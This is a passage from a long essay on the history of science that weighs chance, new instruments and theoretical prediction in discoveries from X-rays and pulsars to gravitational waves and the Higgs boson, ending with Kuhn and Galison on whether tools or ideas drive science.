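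### X-rays and superconductivity

In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was experimenting with a cathode-ray tube, a glass tube with most of the air pumped out, in which a high voltage drives a stream of electrons. He had covered the tube with black cardboard, yet a fluorescent screen some distance away glowed. Neither visible light nor the electrons could have reached the screen, so something else was coming out of the tube. Nobody had predicted rays that pass through cardboard and flesh and cast shadows of bones.

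The popular story that Röntgen noticed the glow by chance is only a hypothesis, because he had his notes burned after his death (Dattani 2026, *Science isn't a series of lucky accidents*). The physicist Philipp Lenard had recently let the electrons out of such a tube through a thin metal window, and Röntgen may have set up the screen to look for them.

The type of tube Röntgen used when he discovered X-rays was not new. William Crookes and others had used similar tubes since the 1870s, and some of these must have emitted X-rays. In February 1890 Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, found unexplained round shadows on photographic plates that he had left near a working tube. He put the plates aside, and realised only after Röntgen's announcement that they were X-ray pictures of coins. X-rays had thus been recorded before anyone anticipated them. The discovery required the tube, but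 the tube can hardly have triggered it, since physicists had owned such tubes for about twenty years and anyone could have made the discovery by wrapping one in cardboard and putting a photographic plate beside it.

The discovery of superconductivity depended much more closely on its instrument. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, a physicist in Leiden, liquefied helium in July 1908. Helium boils at 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero), so he could now cool other materials to temperatures nobody had reached before. Physicists disagreed about what would happen to a metal's electrical resistance at these temperatures. Lord Kelvin had suggested that it might rise, because the electrons would freeze onto the atoms. Kamerlingh Onnes expected the resistance of a very pure metal to shrink smoothly towards zero, and he chose mercury because he could purify it by distillation.

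In April 1911 Kamerlingh Onnes's team found that the resistance of cold mercury was too small to measure. Later that year they saw it fall abruptly near 4.2 kelvin, going from roughly a tenth of an ohm to nothing they could detect over a range of about a hundredth of a degree. They were studying the resistance of cold metals, but nobody had expected a sudden drop.

Better thinking could hardly have led to this discovery sooner. Explaining the jump requires quantum mechanics, which physicists developed only in the 1920s, and even then they took another thirty years to find a convincing explanation, although they already knew about the effect. No other laboratory could have made the discovery first, because nobody outside Leiden had liquid helium until 1923.

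The Leiden notes for that day in April also record that the helium suddenly stopped boiling as the team cooled it further. Below about 2.2 kelvin, liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction and carries heat so well that bubbles cannot form in it. Physicists did not recognise superfluidity until 1938, so the first team with the right instrument saw two remarkable phenomena in one day but understood the importance of only one.

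### Pulsars and the microwave background

In 1934 the astronomers Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky proposed that an exploding star could leave behind a neutron star, a ball of tightly packed neutrons that we now know to be some 10 kilometres in radius. A spinning body that shrinks without losing any spin turns faster, like a skater pulling in her arms:

P₂ = P₁ × (r₂ / r₁)²

Here P₁ and r₁ are the star's rotation period and radius before it shrinks, and P₂ and r₂ are those afterwards. The Sun turns about once in 25 days and has a radius of 700,000 kilometres. Squeezed to a radius of 10 kilometres, it would turn once in less than a thousandth of a second. Real neutron stars spin more slowly than that when they form, because only the core of a star collapses and some of its spin is lost. Still, anyone who took Baade and Zwicky's proposal seriously could have worked out in 1934 that neutron stars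 should spin very fast.

Nobody had deduced from the theory of neutron stars that they would flash. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a research student in Cambridge, was studying distant galaxies called quasars with a new radio telescope. She had helped to build it from about 2,000 aerials, and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed it to catch rapid flickering. Radio astronomers normally averaged their signals over many seconds to suppress noise, but this also smoothed out brief flashes. On the paper charts, which came out at about 30 metres a day, Bell noticed half a centimetre of "scruff" that looked like neither a quasar nor interference. A faster recorder showed a pulse every 1.3 seconds. The next year Thomas Gold explained it as a spinning neutron star that sweeps a radio beam past the Earth, like a lighthouse.

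Neutron stars had thus been predicted, and some astronomers had even looked for one. In 1964 a group in Washington launched a rocket to test whether the X-rays from the Crab Nebula, the debris of an exploded star, came from a neutron star. They found that the X-rays came mostly from a wide cloud. But the pulses were unexpected, and physicists still do not agree on how a neutron star produces its radio beam. Other people had also detected pulsars without understanding them. Charles Schisler, a radar operator for the US Air Force in Alaska, noticed regular pulses in the summer of 1967 and traced them to the position of the Crab Nebula, but did not speak about it publicly for forty years.

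The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, has a longer history of neglect. In 1941 Andrew McKellar, a Canadian astronomer, studied dark lines that molecules of cyanogen (one carbon atom joined to one nitrogen atom) between the stars had left in the light of a star behind them. Molecules that are not rotating absorb light at a slightly different wavelength from molecules that are rotating at the slowest speed quantum physics allows. The ratio of the two numbers works as a thermometer:

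N₁ / N₀ = 3 e^(−5.45 / T)

N₁ is the number of molecules rotating at the slowest speed, N₀ is the number not rotating, and T is the temperature in kelvin. McKellar calculated a temperature of 2.3 kelvin, which corresponds to about 28 rotating molecules for every 100 that are not rotating. If nothing had been warming the gas, almost none of its molecules would have been rotating. Collisions with other particles could have warmed it, so neither McKellar nor his readers treated the result as especially important.

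In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, who were working out the physics of a hot early universe, predicted that radiation left over from it should now fill space at about 5 kelvin. They did not know about the cyanogen. They later recalled asking radar specialists whether anyone could detect such radiation and being told that the equipment was not good enough.

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories were testing a horn-shaped antenna in New Jersey that had been built for satellite communication. They compared the sky with a reference source cooled by liquid helium, and the antenna picked up about 3.5 kelvin more than they could account for, in every direction and at all times of year. They cleaned out the droppings of pigeons nesting in the antenna, but the excess remained. At Princeton, Robert Dicke's group was already building a receiver to search for the radiation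 responsible, which was left over from the early universe, and the two groups got in touch by phone in 1965. An engineer using the same antenna in 1961 had also measured about 3 kelvin too much, but the excess was within his margin of error.

Pievani, in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, asks whether lucky finds like this one really depend on luck or are already "in the air". Penzias and Wilson found the cosmic microwave background by accident, but it was already in the air. Theorists had predicted it, McKellar had recorded it without recognising it 24 years earlier, and Dicke's group was preparing to look for it and would probably have found it within a year or so.

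### Planets close to their stars, and the little red dots

A planet pulls its star around in a small circle, so the star moves alternately towards us and away, and the lines in its spectrum shift. For a star as heavy as the Sun and an orbit seen edge-on, the star's top speed in metres per second is about

K = 28.4 × m / P^(1/3)

where m is the planet's mass in units of Jupiter's and P is the length of its year in Earth years. Jupiter itself makes the Sun move at 12.5 metres per second over twelve years. In 1952 the astronomer Otto Struve suggested, in a short note, that there might be planets as heavy as Jupiter so close to their stars that they complete an orbit in a day. The formula gives about 200 metres per second for such a planet, and Struve thought the best spectrographs of the time could just detect that. He also noted that some of these planets would pass in front of their stars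 and dim them measurably.

Hardly anyone took up Otto Struve's 1952 suggestion that giant planets might orbit close to their stars, because astronomers thought such planets belonged far out, as in our own solar system. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz, using a new spectrograph in the south of France, found a planet with about half of Jupiter's mass circling the star 51 Pegasi every 4.2 days. The planet's pull moves the star at 59 metres per second, too slowly for any spectrograph of 1952 to detect. Mayor and Queloz were searching for companions of stars, so finding a planet was not in itself a surprise, but its tiny orbit surprised nearly everyone who had not read Struve.

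In 2022, the first images from the James Webb Space Telescope unexpectedly showed small, very red points of light from the first billion and a half years or so of the universe. Astronomers now know of hundreds and call them little red dots. Many contain hot gas moving at over a thousand kilometres per second, which usually indicates a growing black hole. Growing black holes normally emit X-rays, but no one has detected any from most of the dots. One popular explanation is that dense gas surrounds each black hole and absorbs the X-rays.

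Two older space telescopes had covered the same patches of sky. Hubble cannot record light of long enough wavelength to show what is odd about the dots. Spitzer could, but its mirror was only 0.85 metres wide, against 6.5 for Webb's. At an infrared wavelength of 4.4 micrometres, the diffraction formula gives a resolution of about 1.3 arcseconds for Spitzer and 0.17 for Webb, so Spitzer blurred most of the dots into their neighbours or missed them. The discovery therefore required Webb and was also prompted by it. Mitchell Begelman, Marta Volonteri and Martin Rees had described something similar in 2006, a young black hole feeding inside an enormous ball of gas, but they did not predict that astronomers would find so many red points.

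### How often surprises follow new tools

Krauss tried to measure how common such cases are, again starting from the Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. According to *Serendipity Revisited (2026)*, a blog post about his study, there were 533 of these, to which he added landmark discoveries from textbooks and "top 100" lists of great scientists. In *Predictable serendipity* he reports that about one in six of the more than 750 discoveries, or roughly 125, involved a serendipitous moment. He found that these discoveries commonly came soon after the first use of a powerful new tool, often in exploratory research. His examples include cells, X-rays, the hepatitis B virus and the planet orbiting 51 Pegasi.

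The figure of one in six depends on what people count as serendipity and on what they chose to report. *Scientific Creativity*, a review of how discoveries come about, cites analyses in which chance played a significant part in about a quarter of discoveries. Reports can also overstate or understate the role of chance. Dattani recounts that the key experiments behind Louis Pasteur's chicken cholera vaccine, supposedly the result of a neglected broth, were deliberate work by his assistant Émile Roux. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin may have needed more luck than the popular story suggests. Ronald Hare, who had worked near Fleming, could reliably reproduce the discovery only with an unusual mould from the laboratory downstairs, a plate that Fleming forgot to incubate, and a cold spell in summer.

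Penicillin also fits poorly with the claim that surprises come from new tools. Fleming found it on a culture plate, a device then about forty years old. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers, is a mixed case. Robin Warren saw it by chance, which led Barry Marshall to infect himself and then prove that it causes disease (Hektoen International, 2022). Pathologists had seen curved bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century but mostly dismissed them because they believed nothing could live in so much acid. Warren used an ordinary microscope, but the flexible gastroscopes of the 1970s gave him fresher samples than his predecessors had.

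A harder problem is that Krauss has argued elsewhere that nearly all modern discoveries use sophisticated methods. If so, the surprising ones will too, and the link between surprise and new tools tells us little. A more informative study would count how many new instruments of a given period led to a surprise within, say, five years, and compare that with the number of surprises from instruments over twenty years old. X-rays would belong in the second group, though Krauss uses them as an example of the first.

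The astronomer Martin Harwit reached a similar view of astronomy decades earlier. In *Cosmic Discovery*, first published in 1981 and reissued in 2019, Harwit (2019) examined who had discovered each major astronomical phenomenon, with what equipment, and whether theory had led them there. Many discoveries were unexpected and unrelated to the theories of the day, and people from other fields made a large share of them. The one consistent trend was that major discoveries followed major innovations in observing instruments. In an interview with *Astronomy* magazine (2005), he went further and said that astronomers had found quasars, X-ray stars, the microwave background and other phenomena as soon as the tools existed.

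That claim is too strong for the microwave background. Dicke had built a sensitive microwave receiver by 1946 and used it to show that any such radiation must be colder than 20 kelvin, and many physicists now think that a determined search could have succeeded in the 1950s. Harwit's sample also favours his conclusion. Astronomers cannot experiment on stars, so whenever they open a new range of wavelengths they are bound to see things they could not produce or test before, whereas chemists can often test an idea by mixing the ingredients. His count also depends on judgements about what counts as one phenomenon. His main point probably survives these objections, but only as a finding about astronomy.

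### Whether reasoning could have drawn up the list

Some things are hard to predict even for someone who knows all the laws of physics, because they depend on history. In 1596 Johannes Kepler tried to explain why there were exactly six planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits. His argument was ingenious, but the number has no deep explanation. The law of gravity allows a star to have any number of planets, and the Sun's planets are the result of how a particular cloud of gas and dust collapsed. In 1781 William Herschel found a seventh, Uranus, with a telescope he had made, and at first took it for a comet. The astronomer John Flamsteed had listed it as a star in 1690.

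Many facts of biology and geology also depend on history. Nobody could work out from chemistry alone which bacteria live in the human stomach, because evolution could have gone differently. The argument applies less well to superconductivity, since cold mercury behaves the same everywhere, whatever its history. Physicists at first lacked the laws they needed to predict superconductivity, and later the calculations were very hard.

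But a thinker can propose what might exist without knowing what does. Struve suggested that giant planets might orbit close to their stars 43 years before anyone found one that did. Baade and Zwicky proposed neutron stars 33 years before Bell detected one. In the 1980s Bruce Campbell and Gordon Walker in Canada could already measure a star's speed to about 15 metres per second, which was precise enough to detect the planet orbiting 51 Pegasi. They were looking for planets like Jupiter, which take a decade or more to complete an orbit, so they followed about twenty stars for twelve years and found no planet they could be sure of. Roughly one Sun-like star in a hundred has a giant planet in a very close orbit, so their sample had about a one in five chance of including one. If they had acted on Struve's suggestion, they might have spent a few nights on each of several hundred stars, and they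 would probably have found such a planet before 1990 with the same equipment.

But people remember Struve and Zwicky because they turned out to be right. Zwicky also wrongly proposed that light loses energy on its way from distant galaxies, which would have explained their redshifts without an expanding universe. A mind that could imagine every possibility would produce an enormous list with few true entries, and checking them would take telescope time. It would therefore need to rank the entries by how likely they were and how easy they were to check. Alpher and Herman's prediction would have come near the top in 1948. Checking it would have taken a few hours in a library, for anyone who thought to look for a molecule that could serve as a thermometer.

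## Predictions that waited decades for an instrument

The microwave background was detected in 1965, 17 years after Alpher and Herman predicted it, even though evidence for it was already in print. Usually no such evidence exists, and somebody has to build new equipment to test the prediction. The confirmation lag is the number of years between a published prediction and its first accepted detection. The table lists five famous cases and roughly the factor by which earlier equipment fell short.

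| Prediction | Predicted | Detected | Lag | What was missing | Shortfall of earlier equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar parallax | 1543 | 1838 | 295 years | Finely divided scales and micrometers, and a way to pick out nearby stars | About 2,000 times in accuracy (Copernicus's own measurements) |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years | Lasers, very still mirrors and, until 1957, agreement that the waves were real | 100,000 times or more in sensitivity (detectors of 1969) |
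| Bose-Einstein condensation | 1925 | 1995 | 70 years | Ways to cool a thin gas with lasers and evaporation | About 5 million times in temperature (coldest laboratory of the 1920s) |
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 years | A nuclear reactor and large detectors | 100,000 times or more in the strength of the source (a gram of radium) |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years | A collider with enough energy and enough collisions | About 16 times in energy (best accelerator of 1964) |

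### Parallax, the neutrino and the condensate

Perryman (2012), in *The History of Astrometry*, puts the error in Copernicus's best measurements at about 10 arcminutes. The star that eventually settled the matter, 61 Cygni, has a parallax, or yearly shift, of 0.286 arcseconds, some 2,000 times smaller. Perryman credits Tycho with an accuracy of about 20 arcseconds, still twenty times too coarse to detect the parallax of the nearest stars. Høg (2017), in *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years*, gives Tycho only about an arcminute, which would make the gap three times as wide.

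Even with a telescope, an astronomer had to read the star's position off a metal scale, and instrument makers needed two centuries to learn to divide such scales finely enough to close the gap. Some observers saw what they hoped to see. In 1674 Hooke announced a parallax of about 30 arcseconds for the star Gamma Draconis, but he was wrong. James Bradley studied the same star in the 1720s and found a yearly shift that had the wrong pattern for parallax. He realised that starlight seems to come from slightly ahead of a moving Earth, just as falling rain seems to come from ahead of someone walking. The Earth moves at 30 kilometres per second and light at 300,000, so the tilt is one part in 10,000, or about 21 arcseconds. Perryman calls this the first direct proof that the Earth moves. Bradley's result therefore confirmed Copernicus's main claim in 1729, more than a century before anyone measured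 a parallax.

Friedrich Bessel, an astronomer in Königsberg, had worked on 61 Cygni as early as 1812 but had to wait for a better telescope, according to Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*. He got one from the optician Joseph Fraunhofer, with a front lens cut in half. With it, Bessel only had to measure the small angle between 61 Cygni and a faint star nearby. He slid one half of the lens along the other until the two stars' images overlapped, and a fine screw measured how far it had moved. In 1838 he published a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds. Reid and Menten trace most of his error to seasonal temperature changes, which altered the instrument slightly, because a yearly change in the instrument looks much like parallax.

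The lack of better equipment explains only part of the delay. Thomas Henderson observed Alpha Centauri from Cape Town in 1832 and 1833 with an ordinary instrument, as part of routine work on star positions. The star's parallax is about 0.75 arcseconds, more than twice that of 61 Cygni. But he calculated it only after returning home, and published in 1839. He could have beaten Bessel by several years if he had known that this star was worth the calculation.

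The neutrino is a case where the missing equipment came from an unrelated project. In some radioactive decays a nucleus emits an electron, and part of the energy seems to vanish. In a letter of December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried it off. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1934 that such particles would pass through almost anything, and concluded that nobody would ever have a practical way to observe one. The expected number of interactions per second is

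R = F × σ × n

where F is the number of neutrinos crossing each square centimetre per second, σ is the target area that each hydrogen nucleus presents, and n is the number of hydrogen nuclei. The area is about 10⁻⁴³ square centimetres. Even 200 litres of water, with about 1.3 × 10²⁸ hydrogen nuclei, would catch at most two or three neutrinos a year from a gram of radium ten centimetres away.

Bethe and Peierls could not have known about nuclear reactors, because nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Near a large reactor F is about 10¹³, which gives around fifty interactions an hour in the same water. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines set up their detector beside a reactor in South Carolina that the United States had built to make material for bombs. When a neutrino (strictly, an antineutrino) hits a hydrogen nucleus, it produces a positron and a neutron. The positron makes a flash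 at once. Cadmium dissolved in the water captures the neutron, which makes a second flash a few millionths of a second later. Cowan and Reines counted about three such pairs an hour.

In 1925 Einstein, building on work by the Indian physicist Satyendra Nath Bose, predicted that a large share of the atoms in a gas would settle into a single quantum state if they were cold enough for their quantum waves to overlap. This is called Bose-Einstein condensation. Almost every gas turns liquid or solid before it gets that cold, unless it is extremely thin. But the temperature required falls as the two-thirds power of the density, so a gas ten million times thinner has to be about 46,000 times colder. The coldest laboratory in the 1920s, Kamerlingh Onnes's, reached a little under one kelvin. In 1995 Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman in Colorado saw a condensate of rubidium atoms at 170 billionths of a kelvin.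 They had slowed the atoms with laser light, held them in a magnetic trap and let the fastest ones escape, which cooled the rest.

Theorists also had doubts about this prediction. Einstein wondered in a letter whether there was any truth in the idea, and George Uhlenbeck argued in 1927 that the sudden onset was a mathematical artefact, an objection he later withdrew. In 1938 Fritz London proposed that superfluid helium was a condensate whose behaviour was partly obscured by the strong forces between its atoms. He was broadly right, and if helium counts as a detection, the lag falls from 70 years to 13.

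### Gravitational waves

In Einstein's general theory of relativity, mass distorts space and time, and accelerating masses send out ripples. A passing ripple stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in the direction at right angles. The strain h is the change in a distance divided by the distance itself. Rainer Weiss, a physicist at MIT who shared the Nobel Prize for detecting the waves, discusses its size in his lecture (Weiss 2017, *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*). Roughly,

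h ≈ (Gm / Rc²) × (v² / c²)

where m is the moving mass, v is its speed, R is the distance to it, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Weiss imagines Einstein trying this on a collision between two trains. With 100 tonnes moving at 100 kilometres an hour, seen from 300 kilometres away, h is about 10⁻⁴². Einstein wrote in 1916 that the waves would never play a significant role in physics, which was reasonable when nobody knew of neutron stars or black holes. For 65 times the Sun's mass, moving at half the speed of light 1.3 billion light years away, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

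For four decades theorists disagreed about whether gravitational waves were real. In 1936 Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen wrote a paper concluding that they were not. According to *The Nanohertz Gravitational Wave Astronomer* (2021), Einstein withdrew it, and his next assistant, Leopold Infeld, later convinced him of the mistake after talking to the paper's reviewer. Einstein and Rosen had used coordinates that broke down in one place, much as longitude does at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet but nothing is physically unusual. They had mistaken this for a fault in the waves.

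At a conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in 1957, Richard Feynman gave a simple argument that gravitational waves carry energy. Two beads fit a little tightly on a stiff rod. A passing wave changes the distance between the beads, but the forces between the rod's atoms keep its length almost the same. The beads therefore rub against the rod and warm it, and the heat must come from the wave. After the conference, most physicists accepted that the waves existed. Some still doubted that two stars orbiting each other would emit them, until observation ended that doubt, according to *Towards detecting gravitational waves* (2021). In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar that circles another neutron star every eight hours. Each year the time it takes to complete an orbit shortens by about 76 millionths of a second, which matches the change expected if gravitational waves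 carry away energy at the rate given by Einstein's formula.

Joseph Weber, an engineer turned physicist at the University of Maryland, left Chapel Hill determined to detect the waves directly. He hung up large aluminium bars that would vibrate if a wave of the right frequency passed, and looked for times when bars 1,000 kilometres apart vibrated together. In 1969 he announced that they had. Weiss (1972), in *Electromagnetically Coupled Broadband Gravitational Antenna*, put the strain in Weber's bars at about 10⁻¹⁶ and calculated that, if the source was at the centre of our galaxy, each pulse would have turned a fortieth of the Sun's mass into waves. At one pulse a day, the galaxy would have used up all its mass in ten billion years, roughly its age. By 1973 more than a dozen groups had joined the search, and Logan (1973), in *Gravitational waves*, reported that none had reproduced Weber's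 results. According to Europhysics News (1993), physicists at Stanford cooled a five-tonne bar to 4.2 kelvin and reached a strain sensitivity of 10⁻¹⁸ in 1981, still a thousand times too coarse.

Weiss's 1972 analysis proposed a different kind of detector, an interferometer, which compares the lengths of two paths with light. Two Soviet physicists, Mikhail Gertsenshtein and Vladislav Pustovoit, had published a similar idea in 1963. The advantage is size. A strain of 10⁻²¹ moves the ends of a one-metre bar by only 10⁻²¹ metres, but it changes a distance of four kilometres by

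ΔL = h × L = 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

which is about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Bars cannot grow to that length because a bar has to respond at the speed of sound, and light is about 100,000 times faster. *General Relativity and Gravitation* (2014) points out that the first laboratory interferometers were far less sensitive than the bars of the day. The case for them rested on the argument that they could be made bigger.

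LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, consists of two such detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana. In each one a half-silvered mirror, the beam splitter, divides a laser beam between two arms at right angles, each four kilometres long. Mirrors at the far ends send the light back, and the two beams meet again at the beam splitter. If the arms match, the crests of one beam fall on the troughs of the other and almost no light reaches the detector. When a wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the crests shift by an angle of

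Δφ = 4π ΔL / λ

For infrared light of 1,064 nanometres, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ radians. Light arrives as separate photons, and with N photons the error in the angle is roughly 1/√N. A 20-watt laser delivers about 10¹⁸ photons in a hundredth of a second, which is about one cycle of the wave. The error is therefore about 10⁻⁹ radians, some twenty times larger than the signal.

*Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott 2016), the LIGO and Virgo teams' report, describes how extra mirrors solve this. One in each arm makes the light bounce back and forth, which multiplies the shift by 300. Another returns light that would otherwise escape towards the laser, raising the power at the beam splitter from 20 watts to 700. By the same arithmetic, the signal is then nearly ninety times the error. The real margin is smaller, because the bouncing light responds less fully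 to fast waves and because photons are only one source of noise.

Ground motion is another source of noise. Even in quiet places the ground moves by about a millionth of a metre, a trillion times too much for LIGO without isolation. So LIGO hangs each mirror from a chain of four pendulums, attached to a platform that senses the ground's motion and moves against it. When the top of a pendulum shakes much faster than the pendulum naturally swings, the weight at the bottom hardly moves, and the motion that gets through falls as the square of the frequency. A pendulum that swings once a second cuts a shake of ten cycles a second about a hundredfold, and four in a row cut it about a hundred million times. The atoms of the mirrors and their supports also jiggle with heat, so the team made the mirrors heavy, at 40 kilograms, and hung them on glass fibres that vibrate very little outside their natural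 frequencies. The beams run through a vacuum because stray gas would disturb the light.

The first version of LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. The upgraded version was three to five times more sensitive in its most sensitive frequency range. On 14 September 2015 the Louisiana detector recorded a wave that rose in pitch for about a fifth of a second, and the Washington detector recorded the same wave seven milliseconds later. To find out how often noise alone would produce such a match, the team shifted one detector's record in time, so that no real wave could line up, and counted the matches. They estimated that it would happen less than once in 203,000 years.

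How fast the pitch rose implied a total of at least 70 solar masses, as measured from Earth. At the loudest point the objects were orbiting each other 75 times a second. With M as the total mass and ω as 2π times 75 per second, Newton's law of gravity gives a separation of r = (GM/ω²)^(1/3), or about 350 kilometres. Only black holes pack so much mass into so little space. According to *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016), the signal was visible in the filtered data without any theoretical model of its shape.

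Mistaken ideas and sceptical reviewers probably accounted for one or two decades of the 99-year wait, and the need for equipment accounted for the rest. Feynman's argument needed no measurement and very little mathematics, so a better thinker could have settled the main dispute by the 1920s. But a detector of this kind needs lasers, which date from 1960. Weiss had listed the main sources of noise by 1972, and the remaining four decades went mostly on reducing them and finding money. He lost his military funding in 1974 because gravitation had nothing to do with the military's mission, and reviewers elsewhere doubted that the method could work.

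The wait did little harm to theory. Physicists believed in gravitational waves well before LIGO detected them in 2015, because general relativity had passed other tests and the Hulse-Taylor pulsar was losing energy as predicted. But they lacked facts that the theory leaves open, such as which black holes exist. According to *Gravitational Wave Astronomy* (2018), most astronomers had assumed that pairs of black holes would be lighter than those LIGO found, although a few theorists had predicted heavy ones. In 2017 detectors picked up waves from the merger of two neutron stars, and a flash of gamma rays arrived within two seconds of them after a journey of about 130 million years. That measurement ruled out several rival theories of gravity in which gravitational waves and light travel at noticeably different speeds.

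### The mass of the Higgs boson

In 1964 several theorists, among them Peter Higgs, showed how particles that carry a force could have mass. The explanation requires a field that fills all of space, and Higgs pointed out that this field should have a particle of its own. Its mass is

m = v × √(2λ)

where v is the strength of the field and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. Physicists knew v, 246 GeV, from the rate at which a particle called the muon decays. But no other measurement gave λ directly, and nothing in the theory fixes it. More thought about the equations would not have produced the number.

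The Higgs boson slightly alters the properties of other particles, and by 2010 precise measurements of those properties favoured a Higgs mass below about 160 GeV. In 2009 Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich predicted about 126 GeV by assuming that no new particles affect the result up to enormous energies and that gravity behaves in a way nobody has proved. Theorists had published many other values, and before 2012 there was no good reason to prefer this one.

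In 2000 the electron collider at CERN fell only about 3% short of the energy it needed to make Higgs bosons by its main method. That method produced a Higgs boson (125 GeV) together with a Z boson (91 GeV), which required 216 GeV, and the collider reached about 209 GeV. CERN then closed it to make room for the Large Hadron Collider in the same tunnel.

Only about one proton collision in several billion produces a Higgs boson there, and only about one Higgs boson in 400 decays into two photons, which are easy to recognise. For each pair of photons with energies E₁ and E₂ and an angle θ between them, the experimenters calculated

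m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ))

Unrelated pairs give a smooth spread of values, but pairs from the same kind of particle cluster at its mass. In July 2012 two teams announced a bump near 125 GeV and a matching excess in another kind of decay. That mass gave λ as about 0.13. It was also the last number physicists needed to calculate how often the Higgs boson should decay in each possible way, so they could test the nearly fifty-year-old theory in detail for the first time.

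### Predictions that new instruments did not bear out

The table contains only successes, so it makes theorists look more reliable than they are. It leaves out failures such as the planet that nineteenth-century astronomers predicted inside Mercury's orbit to explain an oddity in Mercury's motion, and never found. Krauss's lists of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries have the same bias, because nobody wins the prize for predicting a particle that is never found. The table also leaves out predictions that haven't been tested yet, some of which may never be.

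Supersymmetry is the most prominent of these. Physicists developed it in the early 1970s, and it gives every known particle a partner with a different spin. It was attractive because it could explain why the Higgs boson is so light. Quantum effects should push the Higgs mass up towards the highest energies at which new physics appears. The partners would cancel most of that push, but only if they are not much heavier than about 1 TeV. Many theorists therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to find them soon after it started.

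The collider has found none of these partner particles. In the simplest scenarios, the searches rule out partners of the gluon, the particle that binds quarks together, up to roughly 2.3 TeV, and partners of the top quark up to more than 1 TeV. The limits are weaker if the partners decay into particles that are hard to tell apart from ordinary debris, so the data could still contain lighter ones that the searches missed. Supporters can also say the partners are too heavy for the collider to make.

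The Higgs boson was a safer prediction than supersymmetry, because a powerful enough collider was bound to find either the boson or something else that played its role. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker showed that without one or the other, the calculated probabilities of certain collisions would exceed 100% at energies of about 1 TeV. Supersymmetry has no such limit, since the partner particles it predicts can be arbitrarily heavy if physicists drop the requirement that they account for the Higgs boson being light. Each failed search therefore weakens the case for supersymmetry without refuting it.

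In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that united three of the four known forces and implied that protons decay after roughly 10³¹ years on average. Physicists can test this by watching many protons at once. The part of the Super-Kamiokande tank in Japan used for this search holds 22,500 tonnes of water, which contains about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If the theory were right, about 750 of them should decay each year. After more than two decades the team had found no convincing case of the decay that the theory favours, and put the proton's lifetime for that decay above 10³⁴ years, which rules out the simplest version of the theory. Two earlier tanks, in Ohio and Japan, had also looked for proton decay without success, but in February 1987 both detected a burst of neutrinos from an exploding star.

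## Whether science advances more by tools or by ideas

Physicists built the proton-decay tanks in Ohio and Japan to test a theory, and later the tanks gave astronomers a new way to observe an exploding star. The case can support either the view that ideas drive science or the view that tools do. Philosophers and historians have debated the question since the 1960s, mostly using examples like this one, and more recently researchers have tried to settle it by counting.

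### Kuhn, Galison, Price and Dyson

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, made the classic case for ideas in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of assumptions and worked examples from which they learn what to ask and what to expect. As results that don't fit accumulate, some scientists eventually adopt a new paradigm and see even familiar results differently. In 1774 Joseph Priestley, an English chemist, heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. Chemists then believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, so Priestley took the gas for air that had lost its phlogiston and could absorb more. Antoine Lavoisier made the same gas in Paris and came to think that burning things take in part of the air, which he named oxygen. Priestley still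 believed in phlogiston when he died in 1804. Lavoisier owned better balances, but chemists already knew that metals get heavier when they burn, which was hard to explain if the metals were losing phlogiston.

Kuhn also pointed out that Chinese astronomers had recorded new stars long before Europeans, who began to report changes in the sky only in the decades after Copernicus. Both had the same instrument, the naked eye, but the Europeans had believed that the heavens never change. Kuhn overstated the contrast a little, since monks at St Gallen in Switzerland recorded a new star in 1006.

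Peter Galison, a historian of physics, argues in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (1988) that no single layer of science always supports the rest. He thinks the logical positivists, a group of philosophers active in Vienna in the 1920s, made this mistake and Kuhn reversed it. The positivists held that observations accumulate steadily while theories come and go, and Kuhn and his allies replied that a change of theory changes the observations too. Galison instead divides physics into three traditions (theory, experiment and instrument-making), each with its own continuities and breaks. He compares them to courses of brick, laid with staggered joints so that a crack cannot run straight through the wall. A theory can collapse while instrument makers carry on as before, and their steady work holds the science together.

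This requires the three groups to cooperate without fully understanding one another. In *Trading Zone*, Galison compares them to peoples who trade despite disagreeing about what the goods mean, and who develop a simplified common language to do so.

Galison's name is now a label for the view that tools drive science, but he holds that no tradition always leads. In the late 1980s, theory made high-temperature superconductors look so unlikely that some researchers worked on them without telling their bosses. In the same decade, string theorists flourished with no clear prospect of testing their work by experiment.

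One of his targets was Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who claimed that physics would hardly have slowed down without Johann Balmer. In 1885 Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the visible wavelengths of light from glowing hydrogen, which Anders Ångström had measured:

λ = 364.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

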